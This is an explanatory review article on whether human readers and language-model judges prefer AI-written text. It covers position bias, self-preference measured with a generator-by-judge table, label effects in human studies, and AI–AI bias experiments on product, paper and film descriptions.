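# Do people and AI judges prefer AI-written text, and do models prefer the text of the strongest models?

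## How people and models compare texts, and what a preference can mean

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue any text it is given. These models now write summaries, product descriptions, essays and answers to questions. Until about 2023, people did most of the work of judging the quality of such text, alongside simple formulas that count how many words a text shares with a reference answer. Now a language model often does the judging, and sometimes it is the same model that wrote the text.

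People often rate the AI version of a text above the human one when they don't know who wrote each, and models often choose the AI version too. Such a preference can mean several things, depending on how the experimenter asked the question. A model judge is a language model that scores texts or chooses between them, and a generator is the model or person that wrote a text.

### Comparing, rating, and the move to model judges

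In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two texts written for the same task and picks the better one. In a rating, the judge sees a single text and gives it a score, say from 1 to 5. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between the two methods. Comparing every pair takes many more judgments as generators are added, since ten generators make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Rating scales better, but a rater can miss small differences between good texts, and the scores may shift when the judge changes.

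Rating and comparison can also disagree about the same texts. *FairJudge* (2026) addresses this by training a judge with a reward for giving matching verdicts under both methods. Some of the disagreement comes from how judges use the rating scale. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested models as reviewers of academic papers and found that comparison did better than rating because of where the scores fell on the scale, not because it ordered the papers better.

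To turn many comparisons into a ranking, researchers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each generator a strength s and sets the probability that generator 1 beats generator 2 at e^s1 / (e^s1 + e^s2). Elo ratings are similar but are updated after every comparison. Both methods assume that the judge's preferences fit a single scale of strength, which isn't true if the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Some studies have found such cycles in model judges, but Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found them in at most 1.7% of the triples on which a judge had stable opinions. In most of their settings, however, the judge had stable opinions on well under half of the triples.

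Researchers turned to models as judges because people are slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, excluding ties, while two human experts agreed with each other on 81%. Raw percentages like these overstate how reliable a judge is, because two judges who guess will also agree fairly often. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model judges on the same benchmark and found raw agreement with people of 79% to 85%, but a Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) of only 0.38 to 0.51.

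Researchers adopted model judges quickly. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Fewer than 1% of those published before 2023 used a model judge. In 2025, 46% used a model judge and 43% used human judges. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked a model judge against people.

The verdicts are used in benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, in leaderboards that rank models, and in training. For training, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, list reward modelling, in which a model is trained to get high scores from a judge, and constitutional AI, in which a model assesses answers against written principles. Such training can pass a judge's unusual preferences on to the next model.

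### Position bias

In a pairwise comparison, the order of the texts can change the judge's verdict, which is called position bias. Zheng and colleagues measured it by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, to get two answers of about the same quality, and then showing judges each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and Claude-v1 for 23.8%. Most of the changed verdicts came from judges picking whichever answer was first.

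Those are old models, and some newer ones do far better. Norman and colleagues showed judges every pair in both orders and measured how far the first slot's share of wins was from one half. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 0.083, and the small model Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192, so one slot won about 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B was also among the most repeatable judges in the study, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992. Repeating a question in the same order would not have exposed the bias, because a judge that always picks the same slot gives the same answer each time.

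The evidence suggests that a judge's bias toward the first or second slot is not fixed, so it can't be measured once and subtracted. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 795 pairs of summaries on which Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same slot in both orders, and it chose the second slot in 794 of them. Norman and colleagues found a bias of only 0.041 in the same model when it compared chatbot answers. The layout of the prompt also affects the bias. Zarei and colleagues had four judges compare summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles. When the article came before the two summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first slot in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second slot on 1%. When the article came after them, the figures were 7% and 26%. The favoured slot was the one next to the article in seven of their eight settings.

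Position seems to matter most when the judge has little else to base a verdict on. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict on 98.8% of pairs comparing GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but on 67.5% of pairs comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1. Zarei and colleagues interpret their results the same way, although the pairs on which a judge changed its verdict were hardly more alike in content than the pairs on which it didn't.

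*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found similar position bias in human judges and GPT-4-Turbo, and in one condition the humans were more biased. Rating texts instead of comparing them does not entirely avoid position bias. A rating prompt usually lists the possible scores, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) showed that all six judges it tested favored scores at certain places in that list, some the first and others the last.

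The usual remedy is to show each pair twice, once in each order. The experimenter can then average the two verdicts, or count a win only when the same text wins both times and call everything else a tie. This stops a position habit from favouring either text, but it does not show which text the judge would have chosen without the habit. A judge that always picks the first text gives each generator a score of exactly 50%, because each generator's text comes first in half of the showings. The score would be the same even if the judge would strongly prefer one of the texts without the habit.

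Most real judges fall somewhere between that case and a judge unaffected by position. If a judge goes by position in a fraction f of trials and picks the model's text with probability p in the rest, the observed share is f/2 + (1 − f)p. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), a study of models choosing between human and machine text, gives the example of a judge that takes the first item 80% of the time and chooses the machine text in 90% of the remaining cases. The observed share is 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58, so a very strong preference looks like a slight one. The example is plausible, since Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-examined 27 later runs from the same project and found that position decided the outcome for a median of 40% of items, and for 84% in the worst run.

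*DIAL* (2026) discusses adding a term for display order to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the analyst estimates the order effect instead of averaging over it. Zarei and colleagues found that when judges gave one overall verdict, letting them answer "equal" on its own increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight settings. It helped reliably only when the judge assessed the texts criterion by criterion and wrote out its analysis before choosing. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), swapping the order lowered the accuracy of three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on pairs that the test's designers had built to mislead. Swapping is still the sensible default, but a share near 50% after swapping may come from a judge with no preference or from one whose preference the order effect has masked.

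### Four claims that sound alike

Suppose the experimenter has dealt with position and the judge still favours machine text. Any of four claims might be behind it.

1. Readers prefer AI text to human text. To test this one needs human judges, a human and a machine version of the same text, and no byline on either.
2. A judge prefers its own text to the texts of others. Here the judge must be a model that also wrote some of the texts.
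3. All judges prefer the text of certain generators. This takes several judges and several generators, with every judge seeing every generator's work.
4. A judge prefers text labelled as its own. The experimenter has to vary the label separately from the true author, which means lying to the judge some of the time.

Any of these can hold without the others. If every model prefers GPT-4's prose, GPT-4 will too, and an experiment with GPT-4 as its only judge will show that GPT-4 prefers its own text. An authorship label can affect the choices of a judge that doesn't favour its own text when the texts are unlabelled. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly that pattern.

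The term "self-preference" adds to the confusion because researchers use it in two senses, and Panickssery and colleagues use both. In the loose sense, a model favours its own outputs over other texts, whatever the reason. In the strict sense, it does so even though human judges consider the texts equally good, which makes the preference a bias. The loose sense is the more useful starting point because it leaves the reason open. It also covers cases where a model favours its own text without recognising it as its own.

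In 2023, Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology for the possibility that model judges favour their own answers. They compared win rates from model judges with win rates from people. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers concluded that they could not say whether the bias existed. All three models are now obsolete, so the figures are only of historical interest, but the problem with the design remains. When a judge rates its own text higher than people do, it may favour its own text specifically, or it may share a preference with other models that people don't have. Only other models' verdicts on the same text can distinguish these explanations.

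### Separating the claims with a table

The natural design has a set of models both write and judge. Each model writes a version of every item, such as a product description, and each model then chooses between every machine version and a human one. The results fill a square table, which Żatuchin analyses with a simple additive model:

y_ij = m + a_i + b_j + g[i=j]

Here y_ij is the share of trials in which judge j picks generator i's text over the human text, and m is a baseline common to all cells. The term a_i is the appeal of generator i's text to every judge, and b_j is judge j's liking for model text in general. The bracket equals 1 when judge and generator are the same model and 0 otherwise, so g is whatever a model adds for its own text on top of everything else. That is the own-model premium. (Real data also contain noise, which the formula leaves out.)

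In a complete table, g equals the average of the diagonal cells, where models judge their own text, minus the average of all the other cells. Every row and every column contains exactly one diagonal cell. A generator that all judges favor therefore raises both averages by the same amount, as does a judge that favors machine text, so both effects cancel in the subtraction.

An invented example with three models shows why this matters. Every judge has the same taste:

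| Text written by | Strong model judges | Middling model judges | Weak model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Middling model | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Weak model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The judges agree completely about whose text is best, and the strong model wrote it. Viewed alone, the strong model appears to favor its own text, giving it 0.80 and the other two an average of 0.575. The weak model appears to favor the others' texts, giving them an average of 0.725 and its own 0.50. Across all the judges, however, the scores they give their own texts (the diagonal) average 0.65, as do the remaining cells, so g is 0.

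If we now add 0.10 to each diagonal cell, so that every model favours itself, the diagonal average rises to 0.75, the off-diagonal average stays at 0.65, and g is correctly 0.10. The raw comparison is still misleading. The weak model gives itself 0.60 and the others 0.725, so it appears not to favour itself, even though it does so exactly as much as the strong model.

Chae and colleagues found a pattern close to the one in the first table. They had ten models pick sets of story ingredients from a common pool, then had the same models rate the sets. Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets 1.09 points higher than the other models' sets on a seven-point scale, the largest gap of any judge, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's sets among the best. Models that picked poorly gave low scores even to their own sets.

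The subtraction gives one average for the whole table, so a judge that favors its own text and one that underrates its own can offset each other. It also doesn't explain why all the judges like a generator's text, because a_i includes both real quality and anything else they like, such as length. In the summaries that Zarei and colleagues studied, the longer text won 74% of decided pairs until they held all the summaries to a fixed length budget.

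Position bias can also distort g, even after order swapping. If the strong judge in the invented table chooses by position half the time, its column shrinks toward one half, to 0.65, 0.575 and 0.50, and g is about −0.04 even though no judge favors or disfavors its own text. If the weak judge does this instead, g is +0.04. Żatuchin applied the model to the choices of five real AI models and found no premium distinguishable from zero. Because a log-odds scale suits this kind of shrinkage better, Żatuchin repeated the main test on that scale and got the same result.

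## What human readers prefer, with and without knowing the author

People often score AI text higher when they don't know who wrote it, but they also think better of a text when they believe a person wrote it. The same readers can show both preferences.

A blind preference for AI text means that readers who don't know who wrote the texts score the AI text higher, or choose it more often, than a human text written for the same task. Researchers measure this by comparing two different texts. Favouritism towards human text means that readers score the same text higher when they know or believe a person wrote it. Researchers measure this by keeping the text fixed and changing only the source label, which states who wrote it. AI aversion means that readers score a text lower because they know or believe AI wrote it.

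Suppose readers without labels give the AI text an average score of A and the human text an average of H, and readers who see true labels give them A′ and H′. Then

A′ − H′ = (A − H) − (H′ − H) − (A − A′)

When texts are labelled, readers' preference for the AI text equals their blind preference for it, minus their favouritism towards human text and their aversion to AI. Readers who prefer AI text blind may therefore prefer the human text once they see the labels. An experiment that only swaps labels on a single text can measure favouritism and aversion, but not the blind preference.

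### Ten professionals against GPT-4

*Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023) measured all three terms in one experiment. Ten professional writers from the consulting firm Accenture each wrote an advertisement for one of five products (such as an air fryer or an electric bike) and a message for one of five campaigns (such as recycling or eating less junk food), both under 100 words. ChatGPT, running GPT-4, did the same ten tasks.

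Each professional wrote the first text without AI. For the second, they saw GPT-4's text for the same task and could edit it or take ideas from it. GPT-4 also did every task twice, once alone and once with a professional's version to work from. This produced four kinds of text, with ten of each. The researchers always kept GPT-4's first answer.

Then 1,203 people recruited online each read ten texts, all produced by the same method. They imagined that each text was for their own product or campaign, rated their satisfaction with it from 1 to 7, and said how much of a $1,000 budget they would pay to use it. A third of them were told nothing about who wrote the texts, a third read a description of the four possible methods but not which one had been used, and a third were told which one had been used. The four methods and three levels of information made twelve groups of about 100 people.

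The participants who heard nothing about the authors gave these average ratings:

| Who wrote the text | Satisfaction (1–7) | Log of willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 5.29 | 4.83 |
| GPT-4, with a professional's text to work from | 5.23 | 4.85 |
| Professional alone | 4.93 | 4.61 |
| Professional, with GPT-4's text to work from | 4.95 | 4.59 |

Taking logarithms keeps a few very high offers from dominating the average. A gap of 0.22 in logs means the typical offer was about 25% higher for GPT-4's text (e^0.22 ≈ 1.25, or roughly $125 against $100). The ratings depended on who had the final say, and neither the professionals overall nor GPT-4 benefited from seeing the other's draft.

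Knowing the author clearly changed the ratings of only one of the four kinds of text. When participants knew that a professional had written the text alone, their satisfaction rose by 0.09 and their log willingness to pay by 0.18, or about 20%. When they knew that GPT-4 had written it, satisfaction changed by −0.05 and log willingness to pay by −0.01, neither distinguishable from zero. The paper's title refers to this finding, although people often cite the paper only for showing that readers preferred AI text when they didn't know the author.

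With these estimates in the formula, the satisfaction gap shrinks from 0.36 to 0.22 and the log pay gap from 0.22 to 0.03. Readers who knew the authors were still more satisfied with GPT-4's text, but would pay hardly any more for it.

The evidence that readers showed favouritism and no aversion is stronger for money than for satisfaction. The −0.05 for satisfaction has a p-value of 0.35, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.16 to 0.06, so an aversion as large as the favouritism is quite possible. Readers also showed one hint of aversion. GPT-4's campaign messages persuaded them less when they knew the source (4.88 against 5.07 on a seven-point scale), although readers given only the general description averaged even lower, at 4.81.

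Zhang and Gosline conclude that readers favour human authors as such, rather than taking the human label as a sign of skill. Earlier research had found that people think more of a poem when they see a famous poet's name on it, which psychologists call a quality prime. Zhang and Gosline tested this explanation with the middle group, who knew that every text came from professionals at a leading firm, a state-of-the-art AI, or some combination. If knowing that the author was competent raises ratings, this group's ratings should have gone up. But for the texts that professionals wrote alone, willingness to pay stayed the same and satisfaction fell from 4.93 to 4.80.

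I̶t is a sensible test, but a limited one.

A reader in the middle group who respected consultants' writing but not ChatGPT's had little reason to raise a score, since either could have written the text. The label in the informed group also identified the author as an expert as well as a human, so a comparison with an amateur human author would have been useful.

The experiment also covers only very short texts meant to sell or persuade, and the effects are small. GPT-4 alone wrote one text for each task, so the blind preference rests on ten AI texts, though the researchers got answers with much the same structure when they repeated the prompts. The p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the tests seem to treat every rating as independent. A gap of 0.36 with the reported t-value of 5.65 implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 if each group supplied 1,000 ratings, but an implausible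 0.45 if the test used one average per person, with 100 people in each group. Someone who rates one text generously is likely to rate the next generously too, so ten ratings from one person give less information than ten from different people.

### Swapping the labels

Later research also tested false labels. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) had online workers compare human and AI texts in three tasks: a Wikipedia introduction against an AI rewrite of it, two summaries of a news article, and two persuasive passages on the same topic. The AI texts came from GPT-4o, Claude 2 and the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Some workers saw no labels, some saw true labels, and some saw the labels swapped. They made 16,200 judgments in all.

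Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, did the same with literary pastiche. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions in 30 of the styles, and 556 people chose the passage that fitted each style better. In both experiments the labels made a large difference to how often people chose the AI text:

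| Task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| Summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| Persuasion (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |
| Literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |

Readers slightly preferred the AI text when neither text was labelled, but not when the labels were correct. They clearly preferred it when it was labelled as human-written. Zhu and colleagues describe the preference for the human label as "over 30%", which is a relative increase. In the rewriting task, correct labels raised the human text's share of preferences from 48.8% to 64.8%, which is 16 percentage points, or about a third of the starting share.

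The workers were reacting to the labels, not to a quality they could detect in the prose. Without labels, they picked the wrong text as human about half the time in two tasks and 43% of the time for summaries. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, who also could not reliably tell human news text from the output of any of six models.

Every labelled pair in these experiments had one human label and one AI label, so the results can't show whether readers favoured the human label or avoided the AI one. Haverals and Martin's human label also named Queneau, so part of their effect may come from respect for a famous author.

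### When only the label changes

Other researchers give everyone the same text and vary only the stated author. In the largest such project, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 preregistered experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. People consistently rated the writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped to write it, apparently because it seemed less authentic. Particle.news' *Studies Find AI Matches Average Creativity but Trails Top Humans* puts the average drop at 6.2%. Raj says in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that such experiments can't show whether AI writing is good, since the text never changes.

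*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no significant penalty for the AI label. Each of 254 people read one of two 200-word stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attributed to a human, to an AI or to nobody. On a seven-point index, the stories averaged 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with none. The average was about 4% lower with the AI label than with the human label, close to the figure for the much larger project. The experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size, so I would not count it as evidence against a penalty.

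A penalty for stories credited to AI might come from readers assuming they took less time to write. Readers guessed that the story had taken 148 minutes to write when it carried a human name and 6 minutes when it carried Claude's, and those who guessed longer times enjoyed it more.

The penalty also depends on the reader and the genre. Todasco and Cesare found that people with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it carried the AI label, while the label made little or no difference to enthusiasts. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) found that an AI label made readers less absorbed in contemporary fiction but not in science fiction. When writers disclose AI help, readers' quality ratings fall on average and often vary more from one reader to the next, according to *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024).

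People's ratings of a labelled text may not match their behavior. Abel and Johnson gave 654 people the first half of a story by GPT-4, and told half of them that a named human author had written it. Readers who saw the AI label rated the story lower. Both groups could then give up part of their pay, or do a dull transcription task, to read the ending. Abel and Johnson found no difference between the groups in how much they would pay, how much work they would do or how long they spent reading. This held even for the 36% who said they valued human writing more. Zhang and Gosline's readers offered more for human text, but they were spending an imaginary budget.

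In one experiment, readers liked AI-edited abstracts more when they knew AI had edited them. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, showed 69 people with a background in machine learning three versions of a research paper's abstract: the original, the original edited by Llama 3.1 8B, and one the model wrote from the full paper. Readers chose the edited version 45% of the time, against 27–28% for each of the others. That lead came from readers who knew which version was which, who chose the edited abstract 55% of the time. Readers who had to guess showed no significant preference among the three. The result is weak evidence for a blind preference for AI editing. It may show that these readers, all of whom had used language models, approve of researchers writing an abstract and having a model polish it.

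### What blind readers assume

Readers who aren't told who wrote a text still form a view about the author. In Todasco and Cesare's study, these readers guessed that the text took 75 minutes to write, about half the guess of readers told the author was human and about 12 times the guess of those told it was Claude. In Zhu and colleagues' unlabelled condition, workers had to say which text they thought was human before choosing the better one, and their guesses and preferences were related. *Beauty Is Human* makes a similar point about art.

 

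In that work, *Beauty Is Human* (2026), the argument is that when people love AI-generated art, they think a human made it.

A blind preference may therefore depend partly on who readers assume wrote the text. If readers who see no label assume that most texts are human, AI text benefits from a bias towards human writing that it would lose if it were labelled correctly. Adding a human label should then change ratings little, and adding an AI label should lower them more. Zhang and Gosline found the reverse, so their readers can't all have assumed a human author. But they ran their experiment in 2023, and readers' assumptions may have changed since. Readers in Akpinar and colleagues' study suspected that a model had contributed to all three kinds of abstract, including originals from before ChatGPT's release.

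### Fiction and poetry

Readers who don't know the author often prefer AI text in literature too, at least when they are not specialists. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery in which non-experts tried to tell poems by GPT-3.5 from poems by acclaimed human poets. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and they rated the AI poems more favourably.

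Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University asked 1,682 participants to rate short stories. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), participants rated the AI stories higher for quality and engagement, most of all when they wrongly believed that a person had written them. As with advertisements, readers preferred AI writing when they didn't know the author, but also favoured writing they believed was human. The experiment used only three human stories and three by ChatGPT, so different human stories might have changed the result.

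The choice of human texts is a bigger problem in a quiz that the *New York Times* ran in March 2026. Readers saw five pairs of short passages, and 54% of the more than 86,000 participants preferred the AI passages, according to SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors*. The human authors included Cormac McCarthy and Ursula K. Le Guin. But the AI, Claude, had picked the human passages before writing its own versions, and *AI or Humans?* (2026) says that not all of them were especially good. FlowingData's *AI or human writing passages* (2026) adds that short, isolated passages don't test whether a writer can stay coherent over a longer text.

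### Where blind readers prefer the human text

In *I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025), 100 German students and GPT-3.5 wrote stories of up to 400 words from the same 100 prompts. Then 380 people each read one story without knowing its source. They were less absorbed in the AI stories, but found them no more or less novel or entertaining than the students' stories. The researchers attribute the difference in absorption to GPT-3.5's less frequent use of personal pronouns, which may make it harder to see events through a character's eyes. The students were amateur writers. Using 200 stories makes the result less dependent on a few unusually good or bad ones, but GPT-3.5 is a very old model.

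Expert readers show the clearest preference for human text. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. The writers and three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between unlabelled human and AI passages.

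On writing quality, the general readers chose the AI passage about 57% of the time and the experts chose it about 27% of the time. These percentages come from odds ratios of 1.82 for the general readers and 0.13 for the experts. Each ratio divides the AI passage's odds of winning by the human passage's odds in the same pairs, which counts each preference twice, so the ordinary odds are the square root of the ratio. The experts therefore preferred the human passages by nearly three to one, rather than the nearly eight to one that 0.13 might suggest.

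Lay judges and experts looked for different things. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), analysed the reasons that judges gave for their choices. Lay judges mostly wrote about flow, organisation and clarity, and often said that a passage was easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. The experts also agreed with one another far more, with a kappa of 0.41 on writing quality against 0.08 for the lay judges. Because the lay judges barely agreed with one another, their average of 57% hardly shows a shared taste for AI prose.

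Experts who didn't know who had written each passage stopped preferring human authors after Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. They chose the AI passage for quality 58% of the time, and general readers chose it 70% of the time. A program for detecting AI text flagged 97% of the earlier AI passages but only 3% of the new ones. Before fine-tuning, experts were less likely to choose passages that the detector scored as more machine-like, and clichés accounted for part of that effect. The effect largely disappeared after fine-tuning. The experts had preferred human authors because they disliked the habits of the models' ordinary prose.

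## Models choosing between human and model writing

People often prefer AI text when they don't know the author, so a model that chooses it may only be matching human preferences. AI–AI bias is how much more often models choose AI text over human text than human judges do. If people pick the AI text 60% of the time and models pick it 75% of the time, the bias is 15 percentage points.

A model's preference for AI-written text differs from self-preference because the favoured text can come from any model, not only the judge. It also differs from favouring AI as a subject, which *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) measured by asking 11 models for advice on investments, studies, careers and startups. AI appeared in 75% of their top-five lists.

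### Products, papers and films

In the best-known experiment, published in its final version in 2025, Laurito and colleagues collected 109 product descriptions from an online shop, 100 scientific papers with their abstracts, and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B then wrote their own versions, and the same five models served as judges.

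For a product, the models worked from the title and a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description, leaving out the sales talk. For a paper, they got the full text without its abstract. They were also given a target length, because otherwise their abstracts were two or three times as long as the human ones. For a film, they got only the title and the year.

Each judge had to recommend a product, pick one of two papers for a literature review, or recommend a film to buy. The prompt did not mention who had written the texts. The judges saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers left out answers without a clear choice. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, also chose between the human texts and those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They didn't know who had written which text, and they could say they had no preference.

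| Item | People choosing GPT-4's text | Models choosing GPT-4's text | People choosing GPT-3.5's text | Models choosing GPT-3.5's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

Models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions, while people preferred the human-written ones, a gap of 53 points. For abstracts and film summaries, both groups preferred GPT-4's versions, but the models chose them more often, by 17 and 12 points respectively. There was no gap for GPT-3.5's film summaries.

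Both people and models chose the model text more often when it came from GPT-4, the better writer, instead of GPT-3.5. People's share of choices for the model text rose by 7 points for products and 12 for abstracts, while the models' share rose by 23 and 18. So people may also like at least some of what the models liked in GPT-4's text. Żatuchin found in the same project's data that any extra preference models had for their own text was too small to detect.

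The figures for films probably understate the models' preference for model text, because position bias masks part of it. GPT-4 picked whichever film came first in 73% of its choices. If the choices driven by position all went to the first film, and the rest were split evenly between first and second, then position decided about 47% of the choices. In that case, GPT-4 could have picked model text at most 77% of the time, however strong its preference.

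An earlier, 2024 version of the experiment by Laurito and colleagues had fewer generators but a wider range of judges. Mixtral 8x22B chose GPT-4's product text 95% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen1.5 4B chose it 53% of the time. The first prompt had asked for a description that would attract buyers, and the results tended to overstate the product. To test whether this exaggeration explained the judges' choices, the researchers also used a second prompt that dropped that request and withheld the human-written title. With most judges, the share for GPT-4's text hardly changed (from 88% to 87% with GPT-4 as judge, for example), though it fell from 89% to 79% with Llama 3 70B. The share for GPT-3.5's text fell more, so exaggeration may have helped the weaker model.

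### From a gap to a bias

A gap between models and people is not yet a bias, since the models might simply be better judges. Laurito and colleagues' argument that it is one runs roughly as follows:

1. Both texts in a pair describe the same item, so the item behind the model's text is no better than the item behind the human's.
2. Models choose the item with the model-written text more often than people do.
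3. People's choices set an upper limit on what the writing really reveals about the item.
4. The surplus in the models' choices therefore comes from something other than the quality of the item, and is a bias.

The first premise comes from research on discrimination. In the classic experiment, researchers send employers job applications that are identical except for the name, which sounds Swedish on some and Arab on others. Any difference in replies can therefore be attributed to the name. Laurito and colleagues can't isolate the effect of authorship as cleanly, because changing the author also changes every sentence.

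The premise holds up best for products, where the models wrote from the features in the human description. It is weakest for films, because a model that knows only a title and a year has to write the plot from memory. Its summary may contain different or invented events, so a judge could prefer that film for its plot and not for the prose. Abstracts fall in between. The researchers acknowledged in 2024 that a clear abstract is usually a sign of a clearly written paper, so a judge has some reason to go by style. That inference fails in this experiment because the model wrote only the abstract, but the judge had no way to know that.

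The second premise is safe for products but less so for the rest, because so few people took part. Six people can make hundreds of choices, but if one of them dislikes a certain style, that person's choices all lean the same way. If the six people's individual rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of their average would be about 6 points. A gap of 53 points is far larger than that, but a gap of 12 is only about twice as large. The human figures also changed between versions. People chose GPT-4's product text 28% of the time in the 2024 version and 36% in the published article.

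A smaller problem is that the researchers counted people's answers differently from the models'. In the 2024 version, people chose GPT-4's abstract 167 times and the human one 88 times, and 24 times they had no preference. The reported 60% is 167 out of all 279 answers, which treats "no preference" as a vote against the model. The models' shares leave out answers without a choice, and doing the same for people gives 65%. If the published figures follow the same rule, this difference in counting accounts for about 5 of the 17 points on abstracts. The correction hardly matters for products.

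The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which can fail in two ways. One is that models may pick up real signals that people miss. Sellers who give complete, well-organised descriptions may be more reliable on average, and a model that had learned this would favour such descriptions. The model would be wrong to do so in the experiment, where the products are identical, but usually right in a real shop. The researchers granted in 2024 that models might be "superhuman" shoppers, though they thought it more likely that model prose triggers a bias.

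On the other hand, people may dislike model prose for reasons unrelated to the item, in which case the gap would include a human bias against AI writing. The choice of panel matters a great deal here. General readers and trained writers disagreed over literary passages, and Zhang and Gosline's readers preferred GPT-4's advertisements. With a panel like Zhang and Gosline's, much of the 53-point gap on products might disappear.

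The definition measures how far a judge's choices are from people's choices, which isn't always how far they are from a fair judge's. If the two products are the same, an ideal judge should choose each about half the time. But people chose GPT-4's product text only 36% of the time, so a judge that chose at random would show an AI–AI bias of 14 points. The models chose it 89% of the time, far above both 36% and 50%, so the product result doesn't depend on which baseline is used.

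A high share can also come from a weak preference. The 2024 prompt told judges to choose one product "even if the product being described is more or less functionally identical". When nothing else separates two items, a judge with a very slight preference for one style can choose it every time. These experiments don't show how much better or cheaper the other product would have to be for the judge to choose it instead, which is what a seller would want to know.

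### Style, quality and the exchange with Yu

*Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025), published two months after the article, raises three objections. First, the judges were never told who had written a text, so they may have been responding to surface features of style rather than showing "bias against humans as a group". Second, the human texts may have been less polished, especially if amateurs wrote them, in which case part of the gap reflects a real difference in quality. Third, if developers train models to imitate effective communication, a preference for such writing may reflect efficiency rather than prejudice. Yu suggests adding human texts by experts, and is unsure whether the right remedy is to correct the judges or to give more people access to AI writing tools.

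Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answer in *Reply to Yu et al* that most of their human texts were not amateur work. Online sellers often hire professionals to write descriptions, and scientists put a lot of effort into their abstracts. (Wikipedia's film summaries come from volunteers.) They included human judges because models might just be rewarding good communication, and they count a model's preference for AI text as bias only to the extent that it exceeds people's. They largely concede the objection about identity, accepting that judges may be reacting to a characteristic AI style. But they argue that a judge who treats the style of a description as evidence about the product still reasons badly, and that people suffer the same harm either way.

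The reply answers the worry about amateurs well. It is less convincing on quality, where everything depends on the human panel, which both sides agree should be larger and more varied. Kulveit and colleagues make a good point about efficiency, which is that text has to be effective for some audience. If model-written text works better on models than on people, then calling it effective describes the very advantage they were worried about.

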